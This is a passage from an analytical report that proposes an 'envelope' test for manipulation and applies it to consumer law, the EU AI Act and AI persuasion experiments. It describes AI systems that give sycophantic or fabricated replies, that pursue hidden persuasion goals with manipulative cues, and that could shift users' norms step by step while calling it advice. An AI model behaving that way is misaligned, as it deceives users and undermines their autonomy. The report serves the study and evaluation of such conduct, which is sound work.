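Members who know about the selection only reach 0.43, so the pitch counts as manipulation at any width below 0.07. The same repair also identifies a lot of sycophancy. If a user knows that half of a fabricating bot's replies are sycophantic, a reply that agrees with her has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14, while one that disagrees still has a ratio of 1.5. After twelve agreeing replies in a row, a naive user is 99% sure and the informed user is 83% sure.

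Informed members also have drawbacks. As in the boiler example, they turn the envelope partly into a test of the speaker's honesty. They don't help with the prosecutor, because the judge already knows his scheme. They also require an evaluator to work out what the speaker would have said in every relevant state of the world. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion connecting Kamenica and Gentzkow's model with persuasive AI, includes a prediction that merely defining the possible states will be practically impossible in most cases.

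The remaining option is to leave the envelope alone and add a separate rule on truth and selection. A ban on false statements would stop the fabricating bot but not the factual one, so the rule has to cover omissions. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, offers a possible basis. Anna is defending a strongly pro-choice position on abortion to Bob. She leaves out true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him into disagreeing with her. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives it five conditions:

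1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of true information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Anna could object that Bob ends up with a true belief. Breakey answers that the belief is fragile, because Bob may come across the missing facts later and then stop trusting her. She could also be wrong about abortion, and by hiding the facts she loses the chance to find out. She might add that Bob is free to look elsewhere, but he doesn't know he has heard only one side.

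The fifth condition excuses many salespeople because customers expect them to be one-sided. This fits well with the envelope, whose members expect selection whenever the shopper ought to. In that case they stop at 0.43, and the test flags her overreaction. If she has no reason to expect selection, they go to 0.63 as she does, so the test flags nothing and the rule on omissions is needed.

The current rule would not apply to the factual chatbot, which has no aim to persuade and no belief of its own about vaccines. A version for such systems would have to drop the conditions about aims and beliefs and prohibit a pattern of leaving out evidence that the user would consider important. In the simulation, reporting both facts in every round would satisfy this version. Real conversations involve far more facts than anyone can mention, and Breakey allows speakers to put their best points first when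 time is short. This excuse weakens as a discussion gets longer, and a chatbot has had plenty of time to mention the other side after 100 rounds.

The prosecutor also complies with this rule, because he reports everything he learns. But he never orders the tests that would have cleared 30 more innocent people. To stop him, a rule would have to govern which questions he investigates or let the defence order its own tests.

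### Changes in what a person wants

Every repair so far assumes that there is a correct way to revise a belief in response to evidence. There is also a correct way to revise some desires. When a swimmer hears that the pool is closed, ordinary reasoning explains why she stops wanting to go there. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine what someone should want for its own sake.

Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion every evening for a year and comes to prefer it to seeing her friends. She hasn't learned anything false, and perhaps no probability that an evaluator could name has changed. Another woman spends a year going to the opera with a friend and comes to love it. The test flags both the companion and the friend if the envelope's members have fixed desires, and neither if their desires may change in any way. Noggle's ideal that desires should match what a person believes she has most reason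 to do helps somewhat, but a year of conversation can change those beliefs too.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that manipulation has a sharp boundary. He thinks the everyday idea of manipulation relies on an intuition about free will, in which a person's deepest desires have no earlier causes. In reality they depend on her biology, her circumstances and other people. The better a system can predict her, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really her own. People also tend to call an influence counsel when they approve of it and manipulation when they don't.

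For this reason, Byrnes thinks that a desire not to manipulate people is a weak safeguard. An AI system that also had some other goal could shift people's norms towards it in small steps and classify each step as helpful advice. He currently guesses that concepts such as manipulation and empowerment have no exact definition that would be useful for aligning AI.

One commenter replies that a natural definition probably exists, because any general intelligence would need one internally. Such a mind solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the mind would never finish anything complicated, so its parts must have some way of not manipulating each other. The commenter concedes that this doesn't show what the definition is.

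Byrnes answers that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone hurrying to dry a sweater before going out still has in mind her wider aim of looking nice, so she won't shrink it in a hot dryer. The commenter objects that people often do lose sight of their wider aims, and Byrnes replies that they notice afterwards and learn from it. Another participant thinks the argument works without separate parts. A person who needs to remember to buy food will set a reminder, but she won't seriously consider making herself hungrier so that she buys more. There still needs to be an explanation of what keeps her planning from working against the rest of her.

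Even if this argument is right, it may not help much with manipulation between people. The parts of one mind share an overall purpose, which provides a standard for judging when one part has interfered with another. A shopper and a salesman share no such purpose, and neither do a user and a company that profits from her attention.

Byrnes's objection is weaker against the envelope's treatment of beliefs, because the test doesn't depend on whether a belief originated in the listener's free will. Her prior and likelihoods determine a correct posterior, even if every step of her thinking is predictable. Desires have no equivalent of a correct posterior, so a test of reasoning can't distinguish the companion from the friend at the opera.

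A rule based on consent might do better. Byrnes notes that we should ideally judge an influence before it happens, because a brainwashed person would be glad afterwards that it had happened. The woman with the companion would probably have refused at the start if she had known how the year would end, while the other woman might have been happy to learn to love opera. Asking in advance can also give the wrong result. A teenager might refuse lessons that would make him love poetry, and few people can foresee what a year of conversation will do to them. But an AI system that can predict the change could tell the person about it before it begins.

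## How wide the envelope should be

Whether a message counts as manipulation depends on the envelope's width, which the examples so far have chosen to be easy to follow. We can conveniently measure width by the largest factor by which a member of the envelope may overstate the strength of a message. The water-filter pitch took a Bayesian to odds of 6 to 7, and the shopper needed even odds to buy, so a member who overstates the pitch's strength by a factor of 7/6, or about 1.17, would also buy. The salesman therefore manipulated the shopper if the envelope allows a factor of up to 1.1, but not if it allows up to 1.2.

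Bayes' rule describes only the listener at the centre of the envelope, so it can't determine the width. A designer could base the width on the errors people actually make, weigh the harm done by wrong verdicts, or rule out any width that gives speakers unlimited power. She could also publish a score for each message instead of setting a cutoff. Courts face a related problem when they decide how sensible a consumer has to be before the law protects her, and their answers suggest that one width isn't enough.

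### Copying the errors people make

Psychologists have measured departures from Bayes' rule since the 1960s, mostly with urns and poker chips. In Ward Edwards's 1968 example, one urn is 70% red chips and another is 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70–80%, but the correct answer is 97%. The draws have a likelihood ratio of about 30, and someone who answers 70% is treating it as 2.3. Under Grether's rule, that answer corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 on the likelihood ratio, compared with 1 for a Bayesian.

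Sixteen papers on experiments of this kind report enough detail for pooling. Their average exponents are well below 1:

| Experiments | Exponent on the likelihood ratio | Exponent on the prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Those that paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One piece of evidence | 0.70 | no separate estimate |
| One piece of evidence, with payment | 0.86 | no separate estimate |

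People underreact more when they receive more evidence at once, partly because they focus on the proportion of evidence that points each way and neglect how much evidence there is. In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described draws of 6, 12 or 60 cards, with two-thirds of the cards always pointing to the same deck. The median estimates of the probability that the cards came from that deck were 68%, 70% and 70%, while the correct answers were 80%, 94% and 99.9999%.

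These averages should not set the envelope's width, because including people who underreact never changes a verdict. Extending the envelope down to an exponent of 0.20 and, for symmetry, up to 1.80 would excuse a great deal of persuasion based on data about people who are too hard to persuade.

The useful data concern overreaction, which Augenblick and colleagues found mainly with weak signals. Dale Griffin and Tversky found a similar pattern in 1992. They asked people which of two sources had produced a set of signals. In one version, one source gave a favourable signal 60% of the time and the other 25%, so the two were easy to tell apart. In the other version, the rates were 60% and 50%, so the same signals were much weaker evidence. The table gives the median answers, with the Bayesian answers in brackets.

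| Favourable signals | 60% against 25% | 60% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.55 (0.54) |
| 8 | 0.70 (0.98) | 0.66 (0.64) |
| 9 | 0.80 (0.998) | 0.75 (0.72) |
| 10 | 0.90 (0.999) | 0.85 (0.80) |

The answers in the two versions are nearly the same, although the evidence differs enormously. This fits the explanation Augenblick and colleagues favour, which is that people have only an imprecise sense of how informative a signal is, so they treat weak and strong signals as more alike than they are.

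The answers in the last column correspond to exponents between about 1.15 and 1.25. That range is closer to a usable width, but it doesn't settle even the water-filter case. A member with an exponent of 1.15 ends at 0.49 after the pitch and doesn't buy, while one with 1.25 ends just above 0.50 and buys.

Neglect of the prior makes a bigger difference. In experiments that paid participants for accuracy, the average exponents were 0.43 on the prior odds and 0.86 on a single piece of evidence. With those exponents, someone who gives a claim a probability of 1% and hears a message with a likelihood ratio of 10 would end at 50%, while a Bayesian would end at 9%. This is an extrapolation, since the experimenters often used mild priors such as one-third and two-thirds. Still, if the envelope allowed for typical neglect of the prior, most campaigns that make a remote danger seem likely would not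 count as manipulation.

The little evidence on whether practice reduces these errors isn't encouraging. In a 1969 experiment, people received the correct probability after every problem but showed no clear learning over 200 trials. In a 1975 experiment, participants stopped underreacting within 60 problems, but then overreacted to a new problem that untrained people tend to get right.

The pooled figures also can't be used to set a width that admits, say, 90% of people, because they are based on the mean or median answers of groups. Setting that width would require measuring how much individuals differ, and even then it would be a poor standard.

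Suppose they did, and a regulator set the width so that the envelope held 90% of the public. No message can manipulate a member, so at most 10% of people could ever be victims. The effect on messages is worse. If a trick works on 30% of its audience, some of those people must belong to the envelope, because only 10% of the public don't. The trick therefore moves a member and passes, even when it is used on someone outside. Only a trick that works on a tenth of people or fewer can count as manipulation, so a salesman whose pitch fails the test can make it pass by making it more effective. (Measuring excess movement avoids this last result, since the most extreme reactions still count, but it protects no more than the same 10%.)

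If the envelope's width were set to match how credulous the public is, it would change as the public changed. If twenty years of advertising made people more credulous, the envelope would widen, and that advertising would no longer count as manipulation.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A designer can instead choose the width that does the least harm. A wider envelope produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so she should keep widening it as long as the false alarms she avoids would do more harm than the misses she adds.

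Suppose a panel has read 1,000 messages that changed someone's mind and judged 100 of them manipulative. The designer tries four envelope widths, measured in log-odds, and counts the errors at each. These figures are invented. The last three columns show weighted error totals, with each error of the less serious kind counted as 1.

| Width | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 2 times worse | Cost if a miss is 10 times worse | Cost if a false alarm is 10 times worse |
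|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 300 | 310 | 350 | 3,005 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 90 | 120 | **240** | 915 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 20 | **90** | 370 | 235 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 3 | 123 | 603 | **90** |

The middle cost column might describe the sale of expensive loans. A customer tricked by a salesman may lose thousands of pounds, while a lender who has to rewrite an honest leaflet loses much less. The last column might describe warnings in an epidemic, where blocking a sound message could lead to deaths. High stakes therefore call for a narrow envelope only when misses do more harm than blocking sound messages.

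The legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the harm of manipulation varies with its setting. A person tricked into shopping or gambling may lose money, while a person tricked into voting for a candidate loses authorship of her vote, and enough such cases undermine the legitimacy of the election. False alarms are also unusually harmful in an election, because they restrict political speech. A designer who weighs both harms can't set the envelope's width from the ratio alone, since the two have no common unit.

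The best width also depends on how common manipulation is. If only 10 messages in 1,000 were manipulative, there would be about a tenth as many misses at each width. If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, the best width would then rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The envelope for door-to-door salesmen might therefore be narrower than the one for librarians, even if both gave advice about the same purchase.

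The right width also depends on what happens to a message that fails the test. Wrongly labeling an advertisement does much less damage than wrongly banning it, so a regulator could sensibly use a narrow envelope for labels and a wider one for bans.

The weakness of this approach is the panel. The envelope was supposed to replace vague judgments about manipulation, but here it depends on a thousand of them. A defender can reply that the panel needs to judge only clear cases, and that the width then extends those judgments consistently to new cases. That is useful, but if the panel misses a whole kind of manipulation, the chosen width will miss it too.

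### A limit on the speaker's power

A third approach is to consider what a speaker could do to the members of the envelope. It comes from a LessWrong discussion of Stuart_Armstrong's post *Hacking humans* (2017), about AI systems that influence people. Dagon asked whether such a system would be very different from a charismatic human. Armstrong replied that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. A quiet, rational twenty-minute chat seems fine, while depriving someone of sleep and repeating the same thing for twenty days is brainwashing. He worried that an AI system could achieve the effects of brainwashing with only a quiet, rational chat.

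Dagon wasn't sure that effectiveness was the whole difference, and Armstrong agreed that it probably wasn't. A university changes its students' beliefs and values too. When asked what makes such influence bad, Armstrong gave a formal condition. If an AI system can convince any human of any belief it chooses under some set of conditions, then those conditions don't constrain its power and the process is unlikely to track the truth. This separates the university from the brainwasher fairly well. A physics course changes many beliefs, but the lecturer couldn't use it to convince the class of whatever he liked.

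The same idea implies that the envelope is too wide if a speaker can persuade some member to adopt any belief he chooses. Armstrong wrote about convincing every human, but here convincing one member is enough to excuse the speaker.

A speaker who forges laboratory reports can make even a perfect Bayesian believe almost anything if she has no reason to suspect him. Even an envelope of zero width would therefore fail the check, for a reason unrelated to its width. To avoid this, the check should use messages that contain no evidence, or members of the envelope who know how the speaker chooses what to say.

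With that restriction, it excludes any envelope that lets small errors add up without limit over a conversation. It also excludes any envelope that includes a listener who counts copies of a report as separate reports or believes every statement she hears.

Letting the total allowance grow with the square root of the number of messages only slows the speaker down. If the allowance for one message is 0.1 in log-odds, he needs about 8,400 worthless messages to move a member from 1% to 99% confidence. A companion app that exchanges 50 messages a day with its user would reach that number in less than six months. Long relationships therefore need a fixed ceiling on the total.

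Grether's rule does better if the exponent on the prior odds is at most 1, because empty messages then can't move a member's belief past 50%.

The upper limit rules out some bad envelopes but doesn't identify a good one. Stuart_Armstrong makes the same reservation about his own condition, which is sufficient but not necessary to show that safeguards have failed. An envelope could deny the speaker unlimited power by keeping every member within a factor of 50 of the Bayesian answer, but hardly anyone would call its members good reasoners.

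### A score instead of a cutoff

Since none of these methods yields a single defensible number, an evaluator may do better to report each message's critical width than to choose one width for the envelope. The real person's own error shows how far she went beyond the critical width. Suppose the patient in the table's scare story refuses the vaccine once she puts the risk of a side effect at 5%.

| Message | Bayesian ends at | Belief needed to act | Smallest overstatement that moves a listener | Real listener's overstatement |
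|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good laboratory report | 0.63 | 0.50 | none | none |
| Filter pitch with flattery | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.17 times | 4.7 times |
| Repeated boiler advice | 0.43 | 0.75 | 4 times | 5.3 times |
| Baseless scare story | 0.001 | 0.05 | 53 times | 111 times |

The filter pitch and the boiler advice led to similar errors in their listeners. But a small mistake was enough to make someone buy the filter, while the boiler advice persuaded only a listener who made a large one. Reporting only a verdict at a factor of 2 would clear the first salesman and condemn the engineer without showing how close either case was to the threshold.

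Scores also make disagreements easier to locate. Two evaluators who use different cutoffs can still agree that a listener would have to be much less rational to be moved by the scare story than by the filter pitch. If they disagree about the scores, they must disagree about the prior, the strength of the evidence or the stakes, which they can argue about directly.

A low score doesn't show that a speaker is innocent. Flattery was as irrelevant to the filter as repetition was to the boiler, but it scored low because the satisfied customer had already brought the shopper close to buying. The score also changes with the price. Publishing the score works for research and for comparing products, but a court deciding whether to fine a company still needs a cutoff.

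### The EU's average consumer

Consumer law has used an imagined person as its cutoff for decades. In the European Union, the main one is the "average consumer", defined as reasonably well-informed, reasonably observant and circumspect. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace this standard to a 1979 judgment in which the Court of Justice preferred informing consumers to prohibiting commercial practices. Under a 2005 directive, the average consumer is the usual benchmark for deciding whether a practice is unfair. By that benchmark, a practice that distorts only the behaviour of someone "very credulous or naïve" is not unfair.

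In *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered how rational the average consumer is. The Italian bank Compass Banca had offered borrowers optional insurance alongside their loans, covering risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority argued that presenting the two contracts together exploited a framing bias, and that borrowers widely saw them as one inseparable offer. It wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures. The bank refused, and the authority fined it €4.7 million, noting that people who ask for loans often need money quickly.

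An Italian court then asked whether the law should replace its supposedly rational consumer with one whose rationality is bounded. The Court of Justice answered that the existing concept already allows for cognitive biases, because a consumer who is only "reasonably" observant may be subject to them. But national courts must find it "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation, and a risk of bias isn't enough to show this. Hinrichs and De Hert call this a very cautious adaptation and expect national courts to apply it in different ways.

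According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, offering a loan and unrelated insurance together isn't always unfair, even if there is no cooling-off period and the offer is likely to create a framing bias. Once an authority has established that a trader's practice is unfair, it may require a cooling-off period unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

The envelope should not include the average consumer with her biases, because the envelope test passes any message that would move a member. The directive treats a practice as unfair if it distorts the average consumer's behaviour, so an envelope that included her would allow exactly the practices the directive is meant to prohibit.

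The average consumer instead resembles the real listener in the definition, whose response the test compares with the envelope. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, remarked in this case that measures against distorted behaviour would be unnecessary if consumers always acted rationally. Similarly, under the definition, nobody inside the envelope can be a victim. A court can protect the average consumer from her biases only if it accepts that she reasons less well than the listener it compares her with.

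The law on biases therefore implies two limits on error. The first is the envelope's width, which determines how well the comparison listeners reason. The second, which could be called the protection limit, is the largest error a person can make and still be protected by the law. A practice is unfair if it changes the decision of someone within the protection limit but would not change the decision of anyone in the envelope. Measurements of ordinary people are a poor way to set the envelope's width, but they are well suited to setting the protection limit.

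In *Compass Banca*, an evaluator could test for the distortion by showing some borrowers both contracts together and others the insurance contract a week later. If more people in the first group bought the insurance, the presentation mattered. She would then have to ask whether a careful borrower reading the same papers would also have thought the insurance was compulsory. If so, the papers misled good reasoners. If the papers made clear that the insurance was optional and people signed anyway, bias is the stronger explanation.

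The protection limit needn't be the same for every product. In an earlier trademark case that Hinrichs and De Hert discuss, the Court accepted that consumers' attention is likely to vary with the category of goods. A consumer may reasonably take less care when buying a packet of tea than when taking out a mortgage.

### The reasonable consumer in US law

The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar benchmark in its 1983 statement on deception. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it.

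The FTC standard deals with a different failure. The reasonable consumer may reason well but have been given false or incomplete information, like the buyer who believed fabricated ratings. Because good reasoners would believe those ratings, the envelope permits them and the FTC standard prohibits them. The two tests therefore cover some of each other's gaps, but neither would be a good replacement for the other.

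The envelope test flags some influence that the legal standards can miss, such as the engineer repeating his advice until the householder gives in. The repetition tells a reasonable consumer nothing false, so it is hard to call it deceptive under the reasonable-consumer test. European law might treat it as aggressive, but only if it would wear down an average consumer.

When a seller targets a specific audience, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. A company that advertises a miracle cure to people with a terminal illness can't defend itself by pointing out that healthy readers would see through it. In this report's terms, the seller's choice of audience changes the protection limit.

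### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems outright. Cohen criticises the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the article, whose wording later changed in the legislature. The proposal banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of specific groups made vulnerable by age or disability, and it treated only those groups as susceptible to manipulation. But machine learning can also find weaknesses in people who belong to no recognised group.

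In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that went further (quoted in Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023, *Strengthening the EU AI Act*). Point (a) added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. Point (b) added vulnerabilities due to social or economic situation and to "known or predicted personality traits". Both points applied only if the distortion caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

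The Act the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the wider list of techniques and the requirement of significant harm. Its list of vulnerabilities is narrower than Parliament's, covering only age, disability, and a specific social or economic situation. It drops personality traits, so Cohen's objection still applies to point (b). For example, a system could discover that one healthy, prosperous adult can't resist flattery and exploit that weakness, which the list doesn't mention.

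Point (a) could still apply to that case. It doesn't refer to an average consumer, and it depends on whether the system caused a decision that the person wouldn't otherwise have taken. Read literally, it sets no limit on how credulous a protected person can be. The requirement of significant harm partly takes the place of such a limit because it excludes trivial cases, though it does so based on the stakes and not on how badly the victim reasoned.

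The wording needs a standard for an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues propose four parts: the person understands the matter, has accurate information, understands how the AI system influences her, and isn't manipulated. This definition is circular in a rule against manipulation, because applying the last part requires already knowing what counts as manipulation. An envelope could replace that part. A court would ask whether near-rational listeners with the same information would have decided as she did.

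Franklin and colleagues also want the law to protect a person's whole psychological profile, including her suggestibility and how readily she responds to nudges. They oppose a closed list of traits because researchers will keep finding new ones. This would bring the law close to an individual protection limit, under which a court would look at which trait the system exploited in this person, whether or not many other people share it.

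### Separate widths for vulnerable people

Giving each vulnerable group its own envelope, made up of people who reason well for members of that group, would harm the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a man with a failing memory hears the engineer's advice three times and takes it each time as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. He goes from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%, and he buys the boiler. If such forgetting is normal in his group, the group's envelope includes listeners who would do the same, so the engineer passes the test. In the general envelope, everyone remembers the first visit and stays at 43%, so the test flags the engineer.

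The FTC's rule avoids this problem because under US law a misled group member counts against the seller. In an envelope, a group member who is moved counts in the persuader's favour, so copying the legal rule unchanged will give the weakest people the least protection.

It is better to keep one narrow envelope for everyone and vary the protection limit. In this table, members of the envelope can overstate a message by a factor of up to 1.1. The protection limit is a factor of 3 for a general audience, and there is no limit when a speaker has picked out people for their weakness.

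| Message | Smallest overstatement that moves a listener | General audience | Audience picked for its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good laboratory report | none | allowed | allowed |
| Filter pitch with flattery | 1.17 times | unfair | unfair |
| Repeated boiler advice | 4 times | allowed | unfair |
| Baseless scare story | 53 times | allowed | unfair |

Unfortunately, the third column allows the tricks that work only on the most credulous people. So does any rule that doesn't protect the very credulous, including the EU's average-consumer standard. Such a rule has some merit when a shopkeeper talks to the public, because he can't guard against every strange reaction. It makes much less sense for messages that cost almost nothing to send. A fraudulent email that fools one person in 10,000 wouldn't fool the average consumer, but it has a thousand victims if it reaches ten million people.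 When losses are serious, the rule should probably protect everyone, however credulous, whether or not the sender chose his audience.

Children raise a further difficulty because they often lack knowledge as well as skill. A child may not know that a presenter is paid to praise a toy. If the envelope's members know only what the child knows, they trust the presenter too, and the advertisement passes the test however wide the envelope is. For audiences like this, the members should have an ordinary adult's knowledge of how speakers behave. Some honest recommendations to children would then fail the test, but that seems better than excusing anyone who takes advantage of their ignorance.

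Varying the protection limit also requires knowing who is vulnerable, and the speaker may not know. A salesman who meets a forgetful customer once can fairly say he didn't notice the forgetfulness. But a company can't fairly claim ignorance when its system has learned from a thousand exchanges which appeals work on a particular user, even if nobody at the company ever looked at what the system learned.

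## Applying the test to AI systems

An AI system is in one way easier to test than a salesman, because evaluators can run the same system with thousands of people and keep every transcript. The test has five steps:

1. Before the conversation, ask the person how probable the claim is, and what she would expect such a system to say if the claim were true or false.
2. Let her talk to the system, then ask for the probability again.
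3. Fix the benchmark: her own prior, and the likelihood ratio that the conversation deserved given what she knew beforehand.
4. Calculate or simulate where the envelope's members would end, and find the one who moves furthest.
5. Compare that member with her.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that a supplement will improve her sleep, and will order it at 65%. After talking to an AI health assistant she reaches 75% and orders it. The envelope admits listeners who overstate a message by a factor of up to 1.2. The verdict depends on how much evidence the conversation contained:

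| Likelihood ratio of the conversation | Bayesian ends at | Most movable member ends at | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.49 | yes |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.62 | yes |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.71 | no |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.76 | no |

The verdict changes at a ratio of about 2.3, and two competent sleep specialists could easily read the same transcript and assign it different ratios, one choosing 2 and the other 3. This makes step 3 the weakest part of the procedure.

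Her answers are also uncertain. If she might have said 65% on one day and 80% on another, her odds vary by a factor of more than two, far more than the envelope allows. Testing many people averages out much of this noise, and a comparison group that chats about something unrelated shows how far answers drift when the topic isn't discussed. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so evaluators have to cap them.

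Step 4 is trivial if the envelope is a limit on log-odds, because the most movable member multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.2. If the envelope is built from norms or simulated listeners, evaluators have to search for a member who orders the supplement. The conversation passes if they find one, but a poor search can miss such a member and produce a false alarm.

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that ran such a test. The search was narrow and could have missed studies that call the test something else, but the main studies of AI manipulation measure other things.

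### Manipulative cues and their effects

Google DeepMind's study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, is among the most thorough. It consists of nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a view on a scale of 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their view again. About a third read flip cards that argued for one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues, while in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

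Participants then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

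The study separates how often the model uses manipulative cues from how well it changes minds. A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for cues, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. This more than threefold difference had little effect on the participants:

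| Domain | Where both versions of the model beat the cards | Effect of asking for manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, winning petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, getting people to stake their bonus | More strengthened beliefs, otherwise no significant difference |
| Health | Nowhere | More reversed beliefs |

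On health topics, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Appeals to fear or guilt seemed to backfire, as people whose conversations contained them were less likely to move towards the model's goal. People whose conversations contained attacks on an out-group were more likely to do so. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

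Counting cues therefore can't replace measuring effects, and it can also lead an evaluator to treat good advice as manipulation. Another benchmark, *CogManip* (2026), has judgment rules for 15 strategies, and its rule on false urgency covers phrases such as "must act immediately". An evaluator who applied that rule mechanically would flag an assistant that told a stroke patient to call an ambulance at once. That advice would pass the envelope test because all the envelope's members would call the ambulance.

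The measured effects don't identify manipulation either. DeepMind compared how cards and conversation affect the same kind of listener, whereas an envelope test would compare how the same message affects different kinds of listener. If a conversation moves more people than the cards do, the model may have tricked them or simply explained the subject better. The researchers suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the financial details. The results also depend on how persuasive the cards are. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group, and this may partly explain why the model did badly on health.

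The fictitious products could be very useful for an envelope test, however. Participants have no private knowledge of an invented fund, and the researchers can decide exactly how strong each piece of evidence is. That would remove most of the doubt from step 3. The researchers would have to add a question with a correct answer, such as the probability that the risky fund earns more over five years, because how someone divides her money also depends on how much risk she likes. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind was releasing everything needed to repeat the experiments, so other researchers could add such a question.

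### What large persuasion experiments measure

The largest experiments concern political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. They compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Giving people facts and evidence worked best, shifting agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an additional shift of about 0.3 points.

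Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was prompted to focus on giving information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors seem to have been a by-product of these methods, because telling a model to fabricate information produced more false claims without significantly increasing persuasion.

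In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

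The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

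These results could equally reflect manipulation on a large scale or people underreacting to good evidence. Suppose a listener starts at 50% and hears 25 independent claims, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. A Bayesian would end at 92%. If the claims were worthless instead, she should stay at 50%. A listener who moves up 12 points has therefore moved too little in the first case and too much in the second, and neither team measured how strong the claims were.

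Hackenburg and Wagner's team offers three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, and an envelope would treat them differently. Each claim might add a little evidence, in which case good reasoners would move too. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, in which case the verdict depends on whether that argument is good. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That is reasonable when a human speaker has to find each argument, but a language model can produce 37 claims for either side of most questions, so a listener who knows this should give the number itself no weight.

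A conversation full of false claims may also pass the test, because a good reasoner will believe a false statistic she can't check, as she believed the fabricated ratings. In a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes, with 37 claims, a listener has about 23 seconds to read, check and reply to each one. If the envelope allows for limited time, a listener who doesn't check the claims still falls within it. But the AI sets the pace, much as the engineer did with his five-minute offer, so evaluators should give the envelope's members the time they would have had in an unhurried conversation.

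The political questions are another obstacle, because participants rated their agreement with policies, and evidence alone can't determine how much someone ought to agree that taxes should rise. An envelope test would need to ask about the factual claims behind a policy, such as how much money a tax would raise. It could then use the existing method of counting and checking claims, and also judge how strongly each accurate claim supports the conclusion. The 2026 paper's experiment on giving has a similar problem. AI got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but we don't know what the donors came to believe about the charity, so we can't compare them with good reasoners.

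### Simulated listeners

Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message from an AI persuader. In the 84 belief histories they sorted into two groups, 44 people moved an average of 4 points and the other 40 moved an average of 44 points. People in the second group typically jumped early and then drifted part of the way back. If a Bayesian would have moved 20 points in every case, the average person would look only slightly too credulous, even though nearly half overshot by an average of 24 points. Evaluators should therefore compare each person with the envelope before averaging.

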